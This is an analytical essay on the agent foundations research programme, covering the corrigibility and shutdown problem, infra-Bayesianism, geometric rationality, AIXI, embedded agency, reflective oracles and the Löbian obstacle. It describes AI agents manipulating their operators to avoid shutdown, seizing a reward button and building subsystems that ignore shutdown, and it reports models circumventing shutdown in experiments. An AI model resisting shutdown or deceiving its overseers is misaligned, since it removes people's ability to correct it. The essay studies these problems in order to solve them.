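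Alex Altair, an independent researcher, is the clearest advocate of a general theory of agency. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes agency as "substrate-independent", meaning that it is the same phenomenon in a brain as in a computer. Altair admits that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects capture it. His model is the theory of computation, in which mathematicians with a good definition of computing could make progress without checking that definition against each new machine. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticises this outlook as "realism about rationality".

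The demand that understanding come first goes back to Soares and Fallenstein, who limited it to cases where mistakes can cost lives. Altair's earlier post, *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), gives a further reason, that people may get only one chance to build a safe advanced AI.

### The shutdown button

The clearest result against the standard model came early. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build a capable agent that doesn't resist correction. They called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves these properties in any agents it builds. But a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is running, so a robot that only wants to deliver parcels has a reason to stay on,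 even if it attaches no value to its own existence.

They studied a miniature version of the problem, in which an expected-utility agent has a shutdown button. The programmers have a first attempt at the agent's normal utility function, N, which may contain mistakes, and a second function, S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five conditions:

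- If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
- The agent has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.
- The agent has no reason to press it or to get someone else to.
- Any agents that it builds obey the button too.
- Otherwise, the agent maximises N.

Suppose a construction robot gets utility 10 for finishing its work if nobody presses the button, and utility c for shutting down if somebody does. There is a 50% chance that its operators will press. At a cost of 1 to its work, the robot can either talk them out of it, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected utility depends on c:

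| Value of c | Do neither | Talk them out of it | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

When c is 2, shutting down is worth less to the robot than carrying on, so it manipulates its operators to stay on. When c is 20, shutting down is worth more, so the robot tries to get itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do deliberate harm to make its operators press the shutdown button. The robot leaves them alone only when the two options are worth about the same. This balance doesn't last, because an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a new reason to stay on.

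Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had an idea for keeping the balance. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would simply get control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues did this by adding a compensating term f to the shutdown function, where a is the agent's first action:

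U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here E[N | no press, a] is the agent's expected value of N if it takes action a and nobody presses. The compensation adds that amount and subtracts whatever the agent expects to get from S. The agent's total expectation is therefore E[N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses. In the example, leaving the operators alone is now worth 10 and either kind of manipulation is worth 9, whatever c is. The robot won't give up any expected value to change the chance of a press.

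The robot also won't give up any normal utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control cranes. Making the cranes stop when someone presses the button lowers its normal utility by 0.01. If it leaves this feature out, the cranes keep running after a shutdown, which has a utility of −1,000 under S, compared with 0 for a clean stop.

| | Cranes obey the button | Cranes ignore it |
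|---|---|---|
| N if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| S + f if somebody presses | 9.99 | 10 |

The robot builds cranes that ignore the button because doing so saves 0.01. The compensation grows with the harm from an accident and cancels it out, so only the saving affects the robot's choice. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the harm. A solution must address this, because Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes as part of the problem that the AI should want to preserve the switch, even if it can rewrite itself.

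The compensated agent also behaves as if nobody will press the button, which leads it to manage the news. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets utility 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought a better account of counterfactuals might fix this. They were less hopeful about the cranes, because the same cancellation makes the agent ignore the cranes and makes it indifferent to the button.

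### Where Soares and colleagues put the blame

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the results of Soares and colleagues follow straightforwardly from expected utility maximization, so they could hardly attribute them to some exotic extra assumption. Near the start of their paper, they had written that failing to produce corrigible agents was sufficient reason to give up on an approach or methodology. After showing that their own attempts had failed, they said that further solutions might mean abandoning utility maximization entirely, although they didn't know what could replace it.

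By 2015, expected utility was negotiable, at least as a norm for designers. Researchers were asking whether to do without it, which they wouldn't ask about an assumption in a programme's hard core. Newtonians, for example, didn't end papers on the moon by asking whether to do without gravitation.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) describes corrigibility research as at something of an impasse and gives up the assumption that AIs must maximise expected value. Its agents would prefer that nobody pressed the shutdown button, but they recognise duties not to interfere with it and to comply if someone presses it, so they need no balance between the outcomes in which it is and isn't pressed.

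Soares and colleagues kept other assumptions. They expected that removing an intelligent agent's default incentives to deceive its programmers would be difficult in any framework. They also rejected the obvious fix, a penalty for deception, because the agent would look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception didn't cover. They wrote that when a toaster design burns the bread, nobody adds a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a system that never had the incentive to deceive, and a formal explanation of why it didn't.

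Ten years later Altair was still "pretty sure" that there is a "nature-carving concept" of a corrigible agent, meaning one that marks a real division in the world. Altair concludes from the lack of a solution that researchers need to learn or invent more mathematics, though one could instead conclude that corrigibility is a loose bundle of habits with no theory behind it. Altair's conclusion follows the negative heuristic, since it counts the failure against the particular formalism and not against the belief that a good one exists.

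### Is there a default incentive to resist?

The forecast that advanced agents will resist shutdown has met stronger opposition from outside the programme. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines one of Elliott Thornley's theorems, about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or stop others from pressing it. Under six conditions, the agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

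Thorstad objects that this describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down, and that a request to shut down is evidence of danger. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task, 0 to shutting down and −1,000 to a catastrophe, and initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. Then somebody urgently asks it to stop, and it raises its estimate to 5%.

- Before the request: 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99
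- After the request: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5

The agent now prefers to be switched off. Thorstad finds this lesson in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to satisfy people's preferences but must learn them from their behaviour.

The calculation relies on the agent counting the catastrophe as a loss. Soares and colleagues had imagined an agent that doesn't. Its programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. It tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but resists being turned off to stop it drugging people. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) raises the related worry that agents learning from corrections have an incentive to manipulate people into removing obstacles to a higher score.

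The dispute is about how far an advanced system's goals will depart from what people care about. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad accepts this but thinks it is far from showing that such agents would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it has met. Any reward function that favours shutting down in a new situation can be changed by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well, and a sufficiently patient agent that follows it stays on. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown. But this matters only if all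 the functions that fit are equally likely, and Thorstad thinks modern systems generalise better than that, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either.

Neither side has shown how alien a very capable system's goals would be. But researchers working on the shutdown problem take the forecast as given and change other things, and this matters more for identifying the programme's hard core.

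### Giving up the single prior

Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda the field's annual review lists separately, changed the theory of belief. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its probabilities over complete descriptions of the world, and the usual guarantees assume that one of these is true. Kosoy told the interview podcast AXRP (2021) that this assumption fails for real agents. An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, and none can fully describe a world that contains it. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same difficulty as the motive for Kosoy's alternative.

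That alternative is *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, the researcher who writes as Diffractor. It drops the demand for complete descriptions. A hypothesis can state one property, such as that every other digit in a sequence is 0, and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set C of possible environments, which must be closed and convex (it includes its own boundary and every probabilistic mixture of its members). The agent has no probabilities for the members of C, so *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* has it choose the policy π whose worst case is best:

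π* = argmax over π of min over e in C of E[U | π, e]

The authors nickname whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy". If the delivery robot from earlier knows only that the main road is clear with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, that road's worst-case expected value is 5, because it is worth 10 if clear and 0 if not. The back road is certain to be worth 6, so the robot takes it. A Bayesian robot that settled on 0.65 would have expected 6.5 from the main road and gone that way. In exchange, the cautious robot is guaranteed an average of at least 6 if its hypothesis is true.

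The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses themselves and can learn which of them hold.

Ranking options by their worst-case expected payoff does break the independence axiom, though. Suppose the robot knows only that the road is clear with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and can choose a bet that pays 10 if the road is clear or one that pays 10 if it is blocked. Each bet has a worst-case expected payoff of 3. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of 5 whether the road is clear or blocked. The robot therefore prefers the toss to either bet, although it is indifferent between the bets. An expected-utility agent could never do this, because the average of two equal utilities is the same utility.

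Kosoy kept the utility function, the search for the best policy and the ambition of a general theory. One overview, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, even motivates the framework with a thought experiment called "Dutch-booking Bayesians", which turns a kind of argument that Bayesians use against their rivals on orthodox Bayesians themselves. The pseudonymous adamShimi, introducing the work to other alignment researchers, emphasises its results about learning and classic puzzles in decision theory, and presents it as a new theoretical framework within AI alignment, not as a departure.

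### Giving up independence

Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom. His *geometric rationality* uses geometric averages in places where the standard theory uses ordinary ones. The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product, so it is zero if either number is zero.

Say two people want the same robot for an evening. Each gets 1 from having it and 0 from going without. The ordinary average of what they can expect is 0.5 if one of them gets the robot outright, and also 0.5 if they toss for it. The geometric average distinguishes these cases:

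- One person gets the robot: √(1 × 0) = 0
- They toss a coin for it: √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

So the toss is better than either of its possible results because it is fair. Infra-Bayesian agents also want to toss a coin, but their reason is to protect themselves from ignorance, and neither preference is obviously foolish.

Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and is one of the field's central figures, does not accept all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His case is the clearest evidence that accepting them is not part of the programme's core.

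### Giving up completeness

In his post *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley formalises the difficulty and uses a theorem to choose which assumption to drop in his solution. As with the construction robot, if an agent has complete preferences and is indifferent between a short working life and a long one, any small improvement to the long one will make it want to stay on. In the later *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) notes that both of the best-known theorems on the problem assume completeness. He therefore proposes training agents that have preferences between lives of the same length and none between lives of different lengths.

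However much better one life becomes, such an agent never starts to prefer it to a life of another length. With some further conditions, Thornley proves that it maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the various lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it gets shut down. Take an agent that earns money for its user and can spend 1 on resisting shutdown:

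| | Doesn't resist | Resists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 50% | 10% |
| Earnings with early shutdown | 4 | 3 |
| Earnings otherwise | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary expected earnings | 7 | 8.4 |
| Average with fixed equal weights | 7 | 6 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, but Thornley's agent doesn't, because resisting costs it 1 whether its life is short or long, and it places no value on making the longer life more likely. The same reasoning applies if it wants paperclips instead of money. The scheme is attractive because the designers don't need to get the agent's goals right to be able to turn it off.

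Thorstad thinks this sacrifices too much. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on small grids, and scored them by comparing the coins they collected with the most they could have collected in a game of that length. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that picks either length with equal probability and then plays perfectly gets full marks but averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary maximiser chooses the long game and gets 100. Adding coins to the long game can make this loss as large as one likes. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure departs from the everyday meaning of usefulness.

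Researchers still dispute whether gaps in an agent's preferences expose it to exploitation. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems in defence of such gaps, and Thornley relies on the agent making a plan and sticking to it. He doesn't mind if some philosophers consider that irrational, as long as he can train an agent to do it.

That remark shows how far Thornley is from the original project. He calls his work *constructive decision theory*, the use of ideas from decision theory to design and train agents, and he doesn't claim to have found what preference really is. He also narrows the problem by deliberately setting aside two demands made by Soares and colleagues, that an agent repair its safety measures and that it build only corrigible successors. But he keeps more of expected utility than Garrabrant does, and he still predicts that advanced agents may resist shutdown if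 nobody prevents it.

### Agents with parts, and agents that nobody designed

Ngo's *coalitional agency* redefines an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that have their own goals but cooperate well enough to act as one. The board of three directors whose votes formed a cycle is such a coalition, and no utility function represents its preferences. A theory that starts from coalitions has to explain when a single utility function emerges rather than assume one.

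Deep learning was a greater challenge than any of these proposals. The founding agenda discussed preferences that someone encodes as a utility function, but nobody writes down a language model's goals. Researchers could have concluded that their theory described machines that nobody would build.

Instead, they proposed that the network might contain an agent. Training might produce a *learned optimizer*, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which may not be the goal its developers rewarded. Thornley cites Evan Hubinger and others for the warning that agents can learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards. In a 2023 agenda, Altair asks how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an optimizer or an agent. Altair also proposes to prove that anything that optimizes successfully in a wide range of worlds must be like an agent, with a model of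 the world that it uses to choose its actions. This would be a new auxiliary hypothesis connecting the old theory to a technology it wasn't about.

The behaviour of existing models could count as evidence for or against the forecast. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Supporters of the forecast can point to the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Sceptics can point to a later result from researchers at Google DeepMind, who got three leading models to comply every time by explaining how to shut down.

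Altair does neither. He says he can't usefully experiment on existing models because they don't show the phenomenon he is trying to understand. A commenter on his post asks why a theory that doesn't cover today's AI or human beings should apply to the first dangerous systems, which may well resemble both. The question is fair, and Altair's position is what one would expect from someone protecting a hard core.

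### What the cases have in common

| Case | Gave up | Kept | Still agent foundations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues on corrigibility | Expected utility as a fixed design goal | The forecast of resistance; the demand for a formal account | Yes, it is part of the founding work |
| Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism | A single prior; independence | Utility functions; a general theory | Yes |
| Garrabrant's geometric rationality | Independence | A general theory of rational choice | Yes |
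| Thornley's incomplete preferences | Completeness | Expected utility within each length; the forecast | Partly, since it aims at training methods |
| Ngo's coalitional agency | One utility function as the starting point | A general account of agents | Yes, on a broad view |
| Learned optimizers | Goals that designers write | Agents as optimizers; the forecast | On the border with research on machine learning |

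The judgements about which work belongs to the programme are rough. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, where the forum's users collect such work, includes Kosoy's papers and Ngo's June 2026 post *Agents as Webs of Beliefs*. It also includes a post on why agentic AI is the new standard for customer service, so inclusion is weak evidence of membership.

In these cases, expected utility behaves more like Newton's single planet, a first model that everyone expects to replace, than like a hard core. Researchers gave up independence twice and completeness once. Soares and colleagues were prepared to give up the whole framework, though unlike Newton they had no next model in mind. This reading also fits Altair, who writes that an agent does "something like" maximising a utility function and whose research problem is to work out exactly what that means.

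The forecast that powerful agents will resist correction by default has survived better. Researchers in the programme protect it, but so do many people in AI safety who have no interest in theorems about agents. Someone who gave it up would lose the main reason for joining the programme or most of its rivals.

The best candidate for the core is therefore a combination of the last two theses on the list, that agency has a general mathematical theory which doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, and that people need a good part of this theory before they can safely build very capable agents. Kosoy and Garrabrant responded to a defect in the mathematics with different mathematics. When deep learning made the old picture of design obsolete, Altair looked for a theorem that could be used to find agents in trained networks. The speed of AI development hasn't changed his view of what is needed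 either. He notes that others are building the machines anyway, and thinks this makes it critical that a second group works in parallel to understand them.

This core also puts the programme's boundary in about the right place. According to LessWrong's page, some people think resolving the fundamental confusions about agents is necessary for alignment, while others prefer "more prosaic approaches". Altair is friendly to researchers who experiment on existing models, but he thinks they are doing a different job.

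### The case against a shared core

A core like this has little content. Newton's laws, together with some facts about the planets, implied where to look for Mars, but the claim that a good theory of agency exists implies nothing about any particular agent, however many auxiliary hypotheses one adds. No failure could therefore count against it. Doerig and colleagues also proposed a core about how best to study something, but theirs specified the tool, artificial neural networks, while the agent foundations core specifies only that the tool will be mathematical.

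It may also be false. The same commenter suspects that most vague ideas have no clean definition and that computation was a lucky exception. Another commenter replied by listing concepts that came largely from thinking, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity and Turing's machines. Both can be right, because the method may rarely succeed but produce valuable results when it does.

The more damaging objection is that agent foundations researchers aren't all looking for the same thing. Altair says in a footnote to his 2023 agenda that some of them study what an ideal agent should do, others which systems count as agents at all, and others how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle. Researchers with different aims protect different assumptions. Someone who studies ideal agents can accept that no real machine will ever be one, while Thornley can do without a theory of what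 agency is, provided that agents can be trained to meet a few simple conditions. Altair also calls AI alignment "pre-paradigmatic" and says that researchers don't yet understand its basic objects of study. Ngo poses a different problem for the proposed core, because he named realism about rationality in order to criticise it and now contributes to the field.

Thornley and Ngo show that the boundary is blurred. A supporter can reply that Lakatos allowed hard cores to develop slowly, but this concedes that the programme's core is still developing. Kosoy, Garrabrant and Altair most clearly share a habit of responding to each failure with another attempt at a general formal theory. Lakatos would call such a plan for what to try next a heuristic rather than a hard core.

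## What does embedded agency change in the idealized agent?

AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is the closest thing in agent foundations to Newton's one-planet model. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in any environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody can build it, and it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers possible.

### How AIXI works

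Hutter started from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, Solomonoff's predictor sees one bit from its environment each turn and has to predict the bits that follow. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of what it has seen and favours short ones. Hutter let the predictor act as well. At each step k the agent sends out an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until a final step m. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule by which AIXI chooses:

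aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program that might be generating the agent's world, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition on q selects the programs that respond to these actions with exactly these observations and rewards.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.
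- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now to the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. The agent averages over what the world might send back, assumes that it will then take the best action available, and so on to the last step.

This is Shannon's chess tree with a weighted average in place of the opponent's best reply.

Suppose only two programs, both far shorter than real ones, fit everything the delivery robot has seen. The main road is always clear in the 3-bit program and blocked today in the 5-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. The main road is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 6 for the back road, so the robot takes the main road. If the road turns out to be blocked, the 3-bit program no longer matches the robot's history and drops out of the sum.

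The method comes with a guarantee about prediction. Suppose predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If an agent initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/1,024, its total score can never be more than 10 bits below that hypothesis's score. The guarantees about action are weaker. AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if its prior generated the world, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is nearly the definition of AIXI.

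AIXI depends on a sharp boundary between itself and the world. It affects the world only through its actions, and nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. AIXI also needs unlimited computation, since no computer can evaluate a sum over every program. Finally, no program q in that sum describes a world that contains AIXI, because every q is computable and AIXI is not.

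### The four problem areas

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like this *dualistic*. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change, and divide her difficulties into four areas.

| Problem area | What AIXI has and Emmy lacks | What she needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Fixed channels, so that outcomes are a function of its actions | A way to judge actions she won't take |
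| Embedded world-models | More computing power than the world it models | Useful beliefs that fit in her head |
| Robust delegation | A self that never changes | Grounds for trusting a more capable successor |
| Subsystem alignment | No parts | Parts that don't work against her |

The areas overlap. Emmy can improve herself, for example, only because she is made of parts.

AIXI chooses by scoring each possible action with its formula and picking the highest. For Emmy, an embedded agent, her action is one more fact about her world, and if she knows her own program, she may already know what she will do. To find the probability of a result given an action, she would divide the probability of both by the probability of the action, which gives an undefined 0/0 for any action she is certain not to take. She could force herself to try every action occasionally, but the experience can mislead her.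 For example, a security guard whose employer can read its source code may get away with one random theft and learn that stealing is profitable, although nobody would have hired a guard that planned to steal. Worlds that contain copies or predictors of the agent cause further problems, which led researchers to new decision theories.

An embedded world-model can't describe the world completely, because the agent that holds it is part of that world. This difficulty led Kosoy to give up the single prior. If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, its beliefs can swing back and forth forever. A map can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine mapping the route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. Emmy also can't work out everything that follows from her beliefs, so she needs a way to be uncertain about mathematics.

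Even an agent with a good model of the world may not be able to tell how well it is doing. Soares and Fallenstein imagine scoring a machine by how much diamond there is in the world after it has acted. The designers define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, but the machine's best model of the world may be a program that simulates quantum physics, and someone has to identify which parts of the simulation are atoms. AIXI avoids this problem because it maximizes only a reward signal. But if its programmers delivered the reward by pressing a button, AIXI would do best by seizing the button.

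Robust delegation covers any case in which an agent relies on something more capable than itself, including its own future self. Demski and Garrabrant ask what it would mean for a very capable machine to help a toddler who has goals but is confused about the world, and whom clever questions could lead to seem to want almost anything. Pursuing an approximate goal is also risky, because hard optimization tends to find the cases where the approximation fails. A partial remedy is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the highest-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions. If scores in that set are wrong by 0.02 on average and the agent picks from the top tenth, it will overestimate its choice by at most 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 on average. But a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

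Subsystem alignment problems can arise when an agent simply divides up its work. An agent that builds houses might create a helper that cares only about stairs and would fill the house with them. Parts that nobody designed, such as learned optimizers, are harder to align because testing them may not reveal what they will do. Demski and Garrabrant simplify the problem to a program that should always print 1, where a single 0 is a disaster. Some programs of a given length print 1 for an extremely long time before they print 0. The wait needed to rule this out grows with the program's length faster than any computable function.

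### Reflective oracles

AIXI can't model an agent as powerful as itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows why with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Both players are programs with unlimited computing power and a copy of the other's source code. If the first were certain to choose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails, and the first would predict that and switch. If each runs the other's program to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

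Game theorists solve this by letting players randomise, but they have to list the players in advance and treat them differently from everything else. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to model players as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds.

They used an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could settle by itself. A standard oracle can say whether an ordinary program will ever stop, but it cannot in general answer questions about programs that consult it. A *reflective oracle* can. A program gives it another program M, which always outputs 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle compares p with the probability that M outputs 1:

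- If M's probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle avoids paradox by randomising. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M is more likely than not to output 1, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered 1, because M would always output 0, and wrong if it always answered 0, because M would always output 1. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules permit both answers.

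An agent with two actions can now choose by asking one question. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

E's probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent uses the oracle to compare this probability with one half, and takes the action that the oracle returns.

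In Matching Pennies, let s be the probability that the first player chooses heads and t the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability t by choosing heads and 1 − t by choosing tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability t. The second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − s.

- The first player chooses heads if t > ½ and tails if t < ½.
- The second player chooses heads if s < ½ and tails if s > ½.

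If t were above ½, s would be 1, which would make t 0. If t were below ½, s would be 0, which would make t 1. So t must be ½, and by the same reasoning so must s. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its strategy alone, although neither program is instructed to mix heads and tails. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents built like this always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it.

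The last part of that theorem is also a weakness. Two drivers can both keep left or both keep right, and each convention corresponds to a different oracle. Drivers who consult the same oracle have in effect already agreed on a convention, and the theory doesn't explain how they reached that agreement.

The players in this version also know what game they are in. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players of a repeated game will learn to predict one another if each initially gives some probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. It is hard to meet because the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large set that meets the condition and contains environments inhabited by other, equally powerful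 Bayesian agents.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 work had not quite solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they solve it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy, and also a best response to any reasonable beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players are using. They also consider players who know neither the game nor their opponents. These players use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a given margin of a best response, however small the margin, approaches 1. A computer can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close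 it has come.

### The Löbian obstacle

Planning requires some trust in one's future self, as when someone visiting a new city chooses a route in advance and leaves the individual steps for later. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the formal version of this trust. An agent "tiles" if it generates further agents like itself, and it trusts them if it can prove that anything they conclude will be true.

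Suppose an agent A acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster agent B that follows the same rule and also uses T. The notation □P means "T proves P".

1. A can't foresee what B will do, so it has to prove that anything B might do is safe.
2. B does something only if T proves that it is safe.
3. So A needs T to prove □P → P for every statement P of the form "this action is safe".
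4. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.
5. T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

If T is reliable, it doesn't prove that, so A can't approve B, even though B reasons exactly as A does. Löb's theorem is less strange when P is a contradiction, because □P → P then means that T is consistent, and Kurt Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

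A could use a stronger system that proves T reliable. But then B would need a weaker system for its own successor, and each generation could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, each agent in an endless series can justify the next without falling below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper also considers letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

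Trusting successors without proof leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Every day it trusts tomorrow's version to press it, so the button never gets pressed. Demski and Garrabrant think a good theory has to avoid both failures. The results they knew of covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim only to reach some threshold.

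Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make a simple choice badly. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as it can get. It searches for a proof that one choice pays more, and takes the $10 if it finds no proof. Call P the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true). By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, and given enough time to search it takes the $5.

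These problems affect agents that act on proofs, which hardly anybody builds. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raised this objection, noting that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning and that even a proof-based agent must assume a prior over environments. Demski and Garrabrant reply that they don't expect anyone to write future AI systems in formal logic. They study proof-based agents because the failures suggest that researchers have the wrong basic concepts.

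Later work gives that reply some support. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which much of game theory and computer science relies on, become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. It proposes two logics that avoid this. Demski has since restated the question of trust without certainty. In *Abram Demski*, his project description for the research mentorship programme MATS, he represents human science and philosophy as one probabilistic reasoner and progress in AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

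### Embedding AIXI

The simplest way to embed AIXI in its world is to let its theory of the world cover its own actions. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption on an agent they call *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's prior to actions and observations as a single sequence.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in the easiest environment they could think of, one that sends back whatever the agent has just done. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this. The probability it assigns to the correct record of replies falls towards zero, while for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive level. The failure depends partly on the prior, whose probabilities for the next symbol sum to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. When Wyeth and Hutter rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1, the agent learned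 every deterministic environment. It is still unknown whether it can learn environments that involve chance.

This is weaker evidence against joint AIXI than it looks. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and no computer program could generate the sequence the adversary uses. Joint AIXI might never act that way on its own. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, whose actions come from the same class of processes that it has hypotheses about. They admit that this version still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would handle improving itself. They also discuss a more extreme proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a pattern of bits in the world's memory. This proposal seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

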